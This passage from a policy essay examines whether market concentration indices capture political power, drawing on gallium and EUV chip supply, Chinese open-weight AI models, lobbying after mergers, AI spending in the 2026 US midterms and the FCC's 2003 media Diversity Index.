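| Price rises by 5% | $1,000.05 | All of them |
| Price doubles | $1,001 | All of them |
| Price rises tenfold | $1,009 | All of them |
| Supply stops and stocks run out | No chip to cost | None |

If an input made up $400 of the cost instead, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip to $1,400. Some inputs to AI do make up a large share of costs. Electricity is the largest single operating cost of running a model, according to Akimitsu, so an increase in its price affects users more directly.

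Merger law also uses a 5% price rise to define a market. A firm that controlled all the gallium could easily impose one, so gallium would count as its own market, with an index far above 1,800. But a $1,000 chip contains only a dollar's worth of gallium, so the overcharge would be five cents. If the supply were cut off, the chipmaker couldn't make the chip at all. An index of 9,804 doesn't show whether the risk is a small overcharge or a halt in production.

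The damage to a whole economy can still be modest. The US Geological Survey estimated that a ban on gallium and germanium could cost the United States $3.4 billion, about half of it in the semiconductor industry (*China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*). That is roughly 0.01% of annual US output. A government could tolerate such a loss for a long time, unless it fell on the few factories that supply its armed forces.

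### How long it would take to replace Chinese gallium

Bauxite contains gallium wherever it is mined, so geology does not explain China's position in the gallium market. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites a calculation by Frenzel and colleagues that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Refineries could do this without new mines by adding equipment to extract gallium from material they already handle.

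Private companies have a good reason not to install gallium production capacity. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and a new producer would face the same risk. Buyers in other countries would have to pay extra for years, or a government would have to guarantee a price, to protect against a cut-off that might never happen.

A stockpile is a simpler defence because the quantities are so small. The world's entire 2025 output would fit in a cube about 5.4 metres on each side. If a country needed two years to start its own production and had six months' supply of gallium, a ban would give Beijing leverage for the remaining 18 months. With two years' supply, the same ban would achieve little, even though China's share of production would still be 99%.

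### What users of Chinese open-weight models depend on

By Akimitsu's count, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, even though the concentration index by company was below the 1,800 threshold. If open-weight models were like gallium, Beijing could threaten to cut off most of the platform's users.

The 66% figure is a weak guide to usage elsewhere. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's data because it covers a limited range of models and users. They instead counted downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, allowing one download per user per day. In the last year of the data, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads of models less than a year old, and American organisations had 15.8%.

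Most of the remaining downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and online communities, many of whom compress or adapt larger developers' models. One such community was the most popular source, with a 16.4% share. The shares of the ten largest sources give a concentration index of about 460, and the smaller ones could add at most about 100 points. This calculation credits each download to whoever published the file, so China's share would be higher if adapted copies of Chinese models counted as Chinese.

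The shares matter less than the fact that nobody can recall published weights. If Beijing ordered every Chinese developer to stop serving American customers, a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could keep using it. A start-up that uses DeepSeek's own service would have to switch to an American company that hosts the same model, which might take an afternoon. Factories use up gallium and EUV machines need upkeep from ASML, but a model's weights do not wear out, and they work without the developer's help.

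Publishing the weights also removes a safeguard, because the developer gives up the power to withhold its model from police states as well as ordinary users. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but a developer that has published its model cannot stop a government from using it that way. Any state with enough chips can run the model in secret and remove the limits the developer trained into it.

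### Political bias in published weights

A model can influence politics even if nobody cuts off access to it. China's political rules for chatbots apply only to services in mainland China, but a developer that sells at home and abroad has a financial reason to train one model for both markets. The model's published weights might then favour the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, for example, in every country where people run them.

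A researcher could measure this by running a Chinese model and an American one on the same computers, so that filters on the developers' own services do not affect the answers. Both models would answer the same 200 political questions, and graders who did not know which model had written each answer would mark the ones that repeated false official claims. Suppose they marked 50 of the Chinese model's answers and 20 of the American model's, a gap of 15 percentage points. If one request in 200 touched on such subjects, switching from the American model to the Chinese one would add about 750 answers with false official claims per million requests.

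That would hardly matter to a company that uses the model to write code. A news service or a school would ask political questions far more often, and its readers or pupils might not know which model had written the answers. The share of total use is therefore a poor measure of political influence, because most of that use may have nothing to do with politics.

Users of open-weight models have some protection that customers of a hosted service lack. They can test their copy for as long as they like, and the developer cannot quietly change it a week before an election. They can also retrain it, and Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of developers who specialise in adapting other people's models. But few users who download a model to summarise invoices will test it for political slant. The source of a slant has also become harder to find, because the share of downloads going to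 models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Later releases and the chips to run them

Beijing could also block the public release of the next model. Users would keep the old one, but it would fall behind. If the length of task that the best systems can complete kept doubling every four months, as in the invented market of six laboratories, the best systems could complete tasks eight times as long after a year. With a seven-month doubling time, the tasks would be about 3.3 times as long. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by several months, so the total gap would be larger.

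That matters only for some work. A shop that sorts customers' emails could use the same model for years. A bank that uses an open-weight model to look for flaws in its software would be at a disadvantage, because attackers would have newer models. Other developers could keep training the old weights, but they would need a lot of computing power to keep up with the newest models.

Users also need hardware. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at the same compression and needs a server with several specialised chips. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had 17 times as many parameters as the average in 2020, although more users were also downloading compressed versions.

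The supply of those chips is far more concentrated than the supply of models. Akimitsu reports that one company sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins their parts together, which gives that step an index of 8,100. A government that could not recall a model might therefore still restrict the chips needed to run it. Chips a user already has on site would keep working, so a ban would mainly stop the user from expanding. A user who rents computing power could lose it as soon as the contract allowed.

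### Conditions for harmless concentration

The cases differ in whether the holder can refuse to supply, whether others can copy the product, who can overrule the holder, and how long it would take to develop a substitute. The market concentration index doesn't measure any of these differences.

| Capability | Who can refuse? | Can others copy it? | Who can overrule a refusal? | Time to substitute |
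|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Dutch government, under US pressure | Not yet, though China reportedly has a prototype | Dutch parliament and voters | More than seven years so far |
| Gallium | China's Commerce Ministry | Yes, at other countries' alumina refineries | China's leaders | Probably years, unless buyers have stockpiles |
| Published weights | Nobody | Yes, almost immediately | Nobody needs to | Hours or days |
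| The next open-weight model | The developer or the Chinese government | Not before publication | China's leaders | Months |

Of the three, only published weights resemble the piano tuner. EUV machines and gallium both have a concentration index near 10,000, and in both cases a government has used its control over supply against another country. These two cases are evidence against the claim that high concentration is usually harmless. More plausibly, it is harmless only in markets that meet certain conditions.

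The law can take away a supplier's discretion to refuse customers. If the county required the mountain town's contractor to clear the pass for anyone at a published rate, the contractor could no longer demand favours. But somebody has to enforce that duty and write its exceptions. Export licensing moved the choice from ASML to officials, who use it for political purposes the company might never have had.

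Easy copying is the most reliable protection against political control because it doesn't depend on a court or regulator acting in time. Once thousands of people have a copy, no government or court can recall every one. But that also means nobody can take the capability away from those who misuse it.

Accountable control may not protect people outside the holder's country, because a court or parliament that can overrule the holder usually does so only for the benefit of people it represents. Dutch control of EUV exports, for example, is fairly accountable to Dutch voters but not at all to Chinese chipmakers.

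**Substitution has to be quick** compared with how long buyers can wait, which is why the pharmacy's stock of insulin mattered in the mountain town. Buyers can substitute faster by finding other suppliers, or wait longer by building up stocks.

Buyers can be safe from a cut-off without all four conditions. If anyone can copy a product, its buyers are safe even if the developer wants to cut them off, and a large stockpile can protect buyers from an unaccountable ministry. But none of the four conditions prevents political bias in a model, and easy copying spreads that bias further.

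A country can also escape a supplier's leverage while the index stays very high. Suppose refineries in a country friendly to the United States supplied a quarter of the world's gallium and China supplied the rest. The index would be 75² + 25², or 6,250, more than three times the 1,800 threshold. Yet if American factories needed less than that quarter and the friendly country kept selling to them, a Chinese ban would lose most of its effect. If China and a close ally each supplied half instead, the index would be lower, at 5,000, but a buyer that both refused to supply would have no other source.

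## Lobbying after mergers

China's gallium and ASML's machines give governments leverage because buyers cannot do without them. Concentration could also matter politically if companies in concentrated markets regularly used their profits to influence government. A high concentration index would then signal political risk in any market.

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power. The firm has money to spend because competitors don't force it to pass its gains on to customers, and a reason to spend it because a rule that let in new rivals would end those gains. If its influence keeps rivals out, the gains continue and pay for more influence. Zingales calls this a "Medici vicious circle", after the dynasty that controlled the Florentine Republic.

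A valley's only piano tuner has a motive to lobby for a county rule that makes new tuners train for five years, since it would keep rivals away. But a lobbyist would probably cost more than the rule was worth to someone who tunes a few hundred pianos a year.

### Why a merger could increase lobbying

Companies in the same industry often want the same law, but each would like someone else to pay for the lobbying. Suppose the mountain town's county is considering a fuel tax cut that would save the six road contractors $60,000 a year, or $10,000 each. A lobbyist who could win the cut charges $15,000. No contractor will hire the lobbyist alone, although the cut is worth four times the fee to the group. If two contractors merge, the new firm saves $20,000 and has reason to pay. The other four each save $10,000 without paying, so economists call them free riders.

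The merger raises the index from 1,667 to 2,222, but a merger can lead to lobbying without pushing the index past the 1,800 threshold. With twelve equal contractors, each would save $5,000. If the lobbyist charged $8,000, two contractors that merged would save $10,000, enough to justify hiring the lobbyist, and the index would rise only from 833 to 972.

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) adds a second reason, which applies even when companies cooperate perfectly on lobbying. A merged firm keeps more of the gain from a favourable rule because rivals lose part of that gain by competing with each other. In the paper's model, buyers will pay A + R − Q per unit, where A is the size of the market, Q is total output and R is the boost from regulation that favours the existing firms, such as a barrier to imports. Each unit costs 1 to make.

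When A is 11, two rivals together earn 2(10 + R)²/9 and a merged firm earns (10 + R)²/4. An official who would prefer no such regulation loses wR²/2 by granting it, or R² if w is 2, and lobbying has to make up for that loss. The firms push for more regulation until the added lobbying cost equals the added profit.

| | Regulation obtained (R) | Spending on lobbying (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 2.86 | 8.2 |
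| One merged firm | 3.33 | 11.1 |

The merged firm spends 36% more, although it is no bigger than the two rivals combined.

### What happened after US mergers

Cowgill and colleagues tested this prediction by combining merger records with federal lobbying disclosures and campaign contributions for companies that publish accounts in the United States. Their data run from 1999 to 2017 and cover more than 15,000 companies.

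The researchers treated companies that eventually merged as a single unit from the start. If two companies merged in 2008, the researchers combined their lobbying in each half-year before and after the deal, so the total would not rise just because one company had absorbed the other. They also adjusted for combined revenue, industry trends and the election calendar.

Companies choose when to merge, and whatever prompts a merger might also prompt more lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues therefore used a second method based on merger waves, periods when deals become common across an industry. They predicted each group's mergers from the share of its revenue that came from industries in a wave, then measured whether lobbying rose with the predicted mergers.

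| Average change after one merger | First method | Merger-wave method |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying per half-year | +$69,000 to $74,000 | +$142,000 to $179,000 |
| Contributions from corporate political action committees (PACs) per half-year | +$3,900 to $4,500 | +$9,400 to $11,100 |
| Chance of having set up an in-house lobbying team | +1.5 percentage points | +6.7 to 7.3 percentage points |

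Cowgill and colleagues estimate that lobbying spending rises after a merger by roughly 15% to 35% of what merging companies usually spend. The evidence on campaign contributions is weaker, and one of the four estimates is not statistically significant. Trade associations also spent $154,000 to $209,000 more on lobbying per half-year after mergers in their industries.

Two other explanations have little support. Companies might lobby to get a merger approved, but lobbying spending did not rise much in the six months before a merger. A merged company might also attract hostile attention and lobby to defend itself, but companies did not talk more about political risk on calls with investors after merging.

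### How much of this the index would catch

Lobbying rose slightly more when the merging companies came from the same industry, which counts in favour of the index. By the first method, a merger within one industry added about $83,000 of lobbying per half-year, and a merger across two industries added about $75,000. A deal between companies that share no market leaves the index unchanged, so the index would miss most of the extra lobbying from such a deal.

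The study also doesn't test how lobbying varies with a market's HHI. Its main measure is the number of separate companies left in each merging group. As a check, Cowgill and colleagues calculated an HHI within each group, but that figure reaches its maximum once the group has fully merged, even if the merged company has 2% of its market. They therefore have evidence that mergers raise lobbying, but not that lobbying jumps when a market's HHI passes 1,800.

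They call their results "far from conclusive" and leave open what the extra money bought. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power*, a commentary on an earlier version, notes that much lobbying goes unreported and that merged companies may also get better at gaining influence without lobbyists. The 2024 version adds spending by trade associations, but the records don't show which members paid for it.

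### Car dealers and state laws

Moshary and Slattery (2024), in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*, tested the free-rider reasoning more directly. American car dealers care a great deal about state law, including rules that stop manufacturers from selling directly to the public. Using lobbying records from 27 states, they found that the industry spent 55% to 70% more on lobbying after a large merger between dealer groups, or an extra $135,000 to $175,000 a year in the average state.

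If free riding had been holding lobbying back, a merger should raise lobbying only when both companies want something from the same legislature. A Texas dealer group that buys another in Texas gains from a favourable Texas law at both businesses, while a New York group that buys a New Jersey dealer gains from a New York law only at its original business. Moshary and Slattery found that lobbying did not rise after mergers across state borders. This strongly supports the free-rider explanation, because a general improvement in business conditions would have raised lobbying after both kinds of merger.

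They also found that after a merger, bills that dealers supported were 7.2 percentage points more likely to become law. Dealers typically backed 7.2 bills per state each year, so a merger led to about half an extra law a year. If dealers lobby to maximise their profits, the extra laws were worth about $2.8 million to a state's dealers in the first year.

Small car dealers gained real influence over legislation by merging, even though concentration in their industry is far below the levels that usually interest antitrust officials. An official who watched only for a concentration index above 1,800 would have missed this.

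### A study that found no link

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, reached a different conclusion after analyzing nearly one million federal lobbying records from the same years. They tested whether lobbying is more concentrated in more concentrated industries, as critics of big business fear, and found no significant positive correlation. In some versions of the analysis, the correlation was significantly negative. Concentrated industries also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying.

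On average, only about 39 of the 100 companies that spent the most on lobbying were also among the 100 with the most revenue.

The two studies partly measure different things. Suppose a merger raises the merged company's lobbying from $1 million to $1.2 million and its trade association's from $2 million to $2.4 million. Their combined lobbying has risen by 20%, as Cowgill and colleagues would predict, but the company still accounts for a third of it, so McCarty and Shahshahani would find no increase in concentration.

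The studies are harder to reconcile on company size. McCarty and Shahshahani found that when a company's revenue grows by 1%, its lobbying grows by less than 1%. If doubling a company's revenue raised its lobbying by 40%, two companies with equal revenue that spent $1 million each would spend $1.4 million after merging, whereas Cowgill and colleagues' results imply more than $2 million. The results probably differ because a merger removes a rival as well as adding revenue, while ordinary growth may leave every rival in place. Cowgill and colleagues measured mergers directly, so their evidence on the effect of a merger is better. McCarty and Shahshahani describe their work as primarily descriptive, but their comparison across industries is closer to how an observer would use the index, and it gives little reason to treat a high index as a sign of concentrated influence.

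Critics reply that lobbying disclosures are the wrong measure of political influence. A commentary in The Sling argues that wealthy companies and individuals can also pay for research and lawsuits or make large donations, which lobbying records rarely capture. This criticism of both studies is fair, and AI political spending in the United States in 2026 largely supports it.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

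Two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of the money that AI interests directed at the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, while Public First wanted stricter oversight. Both relied on super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate their spending with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
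|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two results pending | 10 of 17 |

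The spending totals and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which took Public First's total from the group itself. The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed Federal Election Commission records. Those records are incomplete because some groups can withhold their donors' names. According to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future's main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly, but its network also includes a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors.

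Brockman and his wife donated $50 million of their own money over the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. A count of corporate spending alone would miss these donations, though it would include Anthropic's, which came from company money.

The concentration index for AI models has almost no connection to these sums. Anthropic had 5.5% of requests on OpenRouter in October, which added about 30 points to an index of 1,627, but it gave Public First about $40 million. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, not all of it for AI causes, and add nothing to an index of model developers because they run an investment firm. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, nearly four times what the two AI networks spent together. He drew on a personal fortune,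 most of which does not depend on Grok's share of the chatbot market.

### Rival developers on opposite sides

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's AI regulation law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in upper Manhattan in June. Leading the Future, funded partly by OpenAI's president, spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First, funded partly by Anthropic, spent $15 million to elect him.

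The free-rider argument assumes that companies want the same law, but these donors disagreed about AI regulation. Cowgill and colleagues allow for such disagreement, noting that lobbying could fall if a market leader merged with a challenger that lobbies against it. In an earlier version of the paper, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2022) modelled concentration and regulation as either strengthening or replacing each other, depending on the industry.

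If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the new company would probably support only one side of such a primary. Suppose it kept the $8 million campaign against the candidate and dropped the $15 million campaign for him. Total spending would fall by 65%, but the company would have more influence over the result because nobody would be answering its advertisements. A researcher who measured political power by total spending would conclude that the merger had weakened the industry.

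This is the best argument that dispersed ownership protects politics as well as prices. But it depends on the owners disagreeing, which having many owners does not guarantee. Six developers that all opposed regulation would be as one-sided as a monopoly. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI that rely largely on technology money. Where developers want the same thing, such as cheap electricity for data centres, the free-rider reasoning would apply, and a merger could well increase their lobbying.

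The donors' spending may also have achieved less than they hoped. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed won, but many of them held safe seats. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. By late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis that HR NEWS summarised.

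The totals could understate the influence of this money if politicians changed their positions to avoid becoming a target. A legislator who dropped a bill after watching Bores lose would not appear in any filing. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of acting on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But the election also gave politicians reason to fear siding with the industry, because voters' unease about data centres helped several Democrats win.

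### The antimonopoly case about AI

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply the older fear of concentrated power to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe AI as a stack of layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications, and argue that a few firms dominate several of them. They argue that an AI oligopoly has political costs as well as economic, social and national security ones, and like Pitofsky, they want the law to take those costs seriously.

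The merger studies support part of the argument that concentration thresholds miss political control. They show that consolidation can increase lobbying and, for car dealers, change which bills become law. The argument is harder to apply to companies that develop AI models, since rival developers opposed each other in the midterms. Chip policy may lack that kind of opposition, because one company sells most AI accelerators and has no competitor of similar size with the money and motive to fight it.

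Unlike merger thresholds, their remedies could also apply to a company that had never bought a rival. They propose separating lines of business and requiring equal treatment of customers, as governments have long done with railways and utilities, along with publicly provided alternatives.

### Influence that needs no lobbyist

On this evidence, officials can reasonably expect more lobbying when a merger raises the index, especially if the companies want the same laws from the same legislature. The level of the index is a much weaker predictor of lobbying, and the 1,800 threshold has no special significance.

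These studies measure disclosed spending and, in one case, the bills that followed. None tests whether concentration helps a company control others through a capability they need. Disclosed spending would not show the bargaining power that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic in its April talks with the White House. To test for this power, a researcher would need to find cases in which a developer withheld a capability, or threatened to, and compare what officials conceded with how long they needed to find a substitute.

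The contractor who owns the mountain town's avalanche machine could get the fuel tax cut by asking the county for it while the pass was shut, without merging or hiring a $15,000 lobbyist.

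## Media ownership rules: a concentration index built for politics

The HHI could not reflect the mountain town contractor's purchase of the local newspaper. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses radio and television stations, adapted the HHI into a Diversity Index that could combine different kinds of news holdings. The index scored how widely ownership of local news sources was spread in each area, and the FCC used the scores to set limits on ownership.

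The FCC's purpose was openly political. In *Broadcast Ownership Rules, Cross-Ownership of Broadcast Stations and Newspapers* (2003), it said it wanted to stop any single owner from dominating public debate. It did not require proof that owners slanted their coverage, because it thought sound policy had to "assume that power is being, or could be, exercised". An AI developer with a decisive capability lead raises the same question of what it would be able to do.

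### How the Diversity Index worked

The calculation had four steps:

1. **Weight each medium.** The research company Nielsen had asked 3,136 households which sources they had used in the past week for local news and current affairs. From the answers, the FCC gave broadcast television a weight of 33.8%, radio 24.9%, daily newspapers 20.2%, the internet 12.5% and weekly newspapers 8.6%.
2. **Divide each weight equally among the outlets.** In a city with ten television stations, each got a tenth of 33.8%, whatever its audience.
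3. **Add up each owner's outlets**, including those in different media.
4. **Square each owner's total and add the squares.**

The FCC chose the HHI formula because the rise in the score after a merger depends on both owners' shares. A newspaper that buys a television station therefore raises the score more than one that buys a small radio station, while a simple count of owners would fall by one in both cases.

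The FCC treated outlets in the same medium as equals for two reasons. Audiences can change, and it wanted to know whether a story that one owner refused to carry could still reach the public through another. It also thought that measuring the audience for news would require officials to decide which programmes were news, which might violate the Constitution.

### Birmingham's score

The FCC published full score sheets for ten cities. Birmingham, Alabama, is the simplest to follow because no company there owned outlets in more than one medium.

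| Medium | Weight | Outlets counted | Owners counted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 33.8% | 10 stations | 8 | 160 |
| Radio | 24.9% | 46 stations | 25 | 43 |
| Daily newspapers | 20.2% | 2 papers | 2 | 205 |
| Weekly newspapers | 8.6% | 1, by assumption | 1 | 73 |
| Internet | 12.5% | 2 types of connection | 2 | 110 |
| Total | 100% | | | 591 |

The two daily papers, the News and the Post-Herald, each received half of the daily newspaper weight, or about 10.1%, so each added about 102.5 points. Nearly a third of the city's score, 183 points, came from entries that did not represent an actual news outlet: a weekly paper that the FCC assumed to exist in every market, and two ways of connecting to the internet.

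If the Birmingham News had bought a company with one television station, the score would have risen by 68 points whether the station belonged to NBC or to Trinity Broadcasting, a religious network.

The choice of weights also affected the scores. The same survey asked people for their primary source of news. With weights based on those answers, television would have counted for 57.8% and Birmingham would have scored about 724. The FCC used the other question because the primary-source answers mixed local news with national news.

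### From scores to limits

The FCC calculated average scores for markets of different sizes and tested how various mergers would change them. It then wrote limits that depended only on the number of television stations in a market.

| Television stations in the market | Average score in the FCC's samples | What a newspaper's owner could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,707 | No television or radio stations |
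| 2 | 1,316 | No television or radio stations |
| 3 | 1,027 | No television or radio stations |
| 4 to 8 | 753 to 928 | One television station and half the usual maximum of radio stations, or the full maximum of radio stations and no television |
| 9 or more | 595 to 705 | Anything the separate television and radio limits allowed |

The FCC used antitrust's concentration thresholds as a guide. It treated a score of 1,000, equivalent to ten equal owners, as the point where concern should begin, but it declined to make 1,800 an absolute limit because diversity was too hard to measure precisely. The 1,800 threshold would have been a poor warning anyway, because even the average market with a single television station scored below it. A merger between that station and the daily newspaper would have raised the score by 910 points, to 2,617.

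In bigger cities, the limits allowed one company to own many media outlets. If the Birmingham News had bought Sinclair's two television stations and Cox's seven radio stations, the combined company would have had 10.1 + 6.8 + 3.8 = 20.7% of the index, and Birmingham's score would have risen by 265 points to 856. The cross-media limits would not have applied, because Birmingham had ten television stations.

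The FCC said the index was useful only for drawing general rules and could not measure diversity in a particular city. Once the limits were in place, the agency did not plan to score each deal. A company would only have to count the television stations in its market, and no official would have to judge the politics of its purchase.

### Why the court rejected it

On 24 June 2004 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent the cross-media limits back to the FCC in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*. The rules had never taken effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC Media Ownership Rules* (2004).

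The court accepted the idea of a separate political rule. It rejected the media companies' claim that ownership limits on local television merely duplicated antitrust, since antitrust officials try to prevent higher prices and the FCC also protects diversity of viewpoints. One party had calculated that 85% of television station mergers since 2000 were too small for the antitrust agencies' notification rules. The court also agreed that the FCC could decide how much concentration was too much. But it found several faults in how the FCC had used the index:

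- **The FCC treated similar media differently.** It left out cable television because there was little evidence that cable carried independent local news. It included the internet, although most local news online came from the websites of newspapers and television stations that it had already counted.
- **Equal shares produced absurd results.** New York had 23 television stations, so the one that belonged to Dutchess Community College received 1.5% of the index. The New York Times Company, with its newspaper and a radio station, received 1.4%. To accept this, the court wrote, it would have "to abandon both logic and reality".
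- **The limits did not follow the scores.** In markets with five television stations, the FCC allowed a newspaper to combine with one television station and half the permitted radio stations, which raised the score by 393 points on average. It banned a newspaper from owning two television stations, which raised the score by 376.
- **The public had no chance to comment.** The FCC had not shown anyone the index before relying on it, and the court advised it to do so next time.

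The court did not mention a stranger result from the New York score sheet, where Gannett's six suburban dailies received 5.8% of the index, more than four times the share of the New York Times Company.

The index's most serious fault was that it counted the available outlets without measuring how much people used each one. An AI index that gave every developer an equal share would have the same fault. The court pointed to a remedy. Nielsen had avoided the constitutional problem by asking people where they got their local news, and a survey could cover particular outlets in the same way.

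Chief Judge Scirica dissented in *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* from the decision to send the rules back to the FCC. He argued that nobody can measure a marketplace of ideas with mathematical certainty, and that the FCC should have been free to try its rules and correct them at the next regular review. He thought elected officials should answer for such choices, and judges should not replace the agency's judgement with their own.

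The FCC abandoned the index in its next ownership review. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's later decision to repeal its remaining limits on owning both a newspaper and a station in the same market.

### Prat's index of media power

In *Media Power* (2018), the economist Andrea Prat defined a media organisation's power as its ability to make people vote differently from how they would if reporting were unbiased. His index estimates the most influence an owner could have under a range of assumptions about how voters think and where they get news, but it does not show that any owner has used that influence.

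Kennedy and Prat (2019) start with a table in which each row is a person and each column is a news source. A cell contains 1 if the person follows the source and 0 if not. Someone who follows four sources is counted as giving each a quarter of their attention. A source's attention share is the average fraction of attention it gets from all voters, including those who don't follow it.

Two newspapers with the same market share can therefore have very different power. Suppose that in a town of 100 voters, 25 read only the Courier, and another 25 read the Herald and follow four other sources. The papers sell the same number of copies, but the Courier's attention share is 25% and the Herald's is 5%. If the Courier hides a scandal, its readers may never hear of it, while the Herald's readers could still learn of a scandal their paper hid from their other sources.

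The index also counts ownership across media. The World Economic Forum (2014) explains that the 2012 figure for Rupert Murdoch's News Corp combined Fox and the Wall Street Journal. The HHI would normally count them in separate markets.

A simplified version of the reasoning shows how attention might become votes. Suppose a voter supports whichever candidate gets the most favourable coverage in the news she sees, and an owner with a share g of her attention always favours one candidate. That candidate wins her vote with more than this fraction of the remaining coverage:

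(0.5 − g)/(1 − g)

If g is 20%, the candidate needs 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If g is 8%, the candidate needs 45.7%. According to Columbia Business School, Prat and Kennedy found that at least one media organisation had an attention share of 8% or more in each of the 36 countries they studied.

The voter in this example never notices the bias. A voter who did would discount the coverage, and an owner facing only such voters would have no power. If a quarter of the electorate were as trusting as she is, and an 8% attention share moved 8% of them, the owner could change about 2% of all votes, which could decide a close election but not a lopsided one.

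The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* explains how regulators could use attention shares in a separate review of media mergers. They would make fewer arbitrary choices than the FCC did, because the weights come from survey answers. But following a source is still a crude measure, since the table counts someone who glances at a headline the same as someone who reads for an hour.

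### The European media-pluralism test

The European Media Freedom Act relies on judgement and sets no numerical threshold. Since August 2025 it has required EU member states to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism and editorial independence. The assessment is separate from competition review, so a deal can pass one and fail the other. National authorities must consider:

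- the effect on public opinion and on the variety of media available, including the owners' other media and non-media businesses;
- the safeguards for editorial independence;
- whether the companies could survive without the merger;
- any relevant findings about media freedom in the European Commission's annual rule of law report;
- any promises the companies make to protect pluralism.

If a merger is likely to affect the EU's internal market, the national authority must also consult the European Board for Media Services, a body of national media regulators. The authority makes the final decision, but it must take the utmost account of the Board's opinion and give written reasons for departing from it.

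Hungary shows why an outside opinion might help. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 pro-government news outlets handed them to a single foundation. The government exempted the transfer from review by declaring it to be of national strategic importance. A government with that much control over the process could also ignore the Board, though it would now have to defend its reasons to other countries' regulators.

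### What each test would need for AI

A Diversity Index for AI would need a list of capabilities, a weight for each and a way to measure each developer's share. Suppose officials gave routine work a weight of 90% and advanced hacking 10%. Six developers divide the routine work equally, so each gets 15%, and one of the six is the only developer with the hacking capability. Its total is 25%, and the score is:

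25² + 5 × 15² = 1,750

The score is below 1,800, although one company controls a capability that nobody else has. If officials raised the weight for hacking to 13%, the score would be about 1,808. Households could tell Nielsen where they got their news, but no survey can establish how much hacking matters compared with routine work. Officials would have to choose the weight themselves, and their choice could determine whether the score exceeds 1,800. They would also have to inspect unreleased models, which have no users to survey.

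Prat's method would adapt more easily to one kind of AI power, chatbots' influence on voters. Researchers would ask people where they get political information and trace each chatbot to the developer of its underlying model. If 30% of voters used one developer's chatbot as one of three sources, the developer's attention share would be 10%, and a merger with a broadcaster would add the broadcaster's share. The method would miss a developer that could break into a ministry's network, because that power doesn't depend on anyone's attention. To cover it, researchers would have to replace votes with other outcomes, such as the decisions a government would change to avoid losing access. They would lack a common unit for adding up those outcomes.

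The European test needs the least new data, and authorities already have to consider owners' non-media businesses. It also covers online platforms that give access to media content. But it applies only to mergers as EU merger law defines them, which requires a change of control. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, the owner of the social network X, may not qualify, because Musk already controlled both companies. The law would need a different trigger to cover the invented laboratory that built a 15-month lead by itself. One possibility is a developer's own finding that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, such as OpenAI's Critical designation for Astra.

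### Political pressure on merger review

Whoever applies a political test gains some of the power the test is supposed to limit, as critics argued in the debate over consumer welfare. Recent US cases strengthen that argument.

The FCC must find that the transfer of a broadcast licence serves the public interest, a test that leaves it far more discretion than counting television stations would. In July 2025 Paramount, the owner of the CBS network, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over an edited interview. About three weeks later the FCC approved Paramount's $8 billion merger with Skydance. Paramount said the lawsuit and the merger were unrelated, and the timing alone doesn't prove otherwise. But while seeking the FCC's approval, Skydance had promised the agency that it would appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS.

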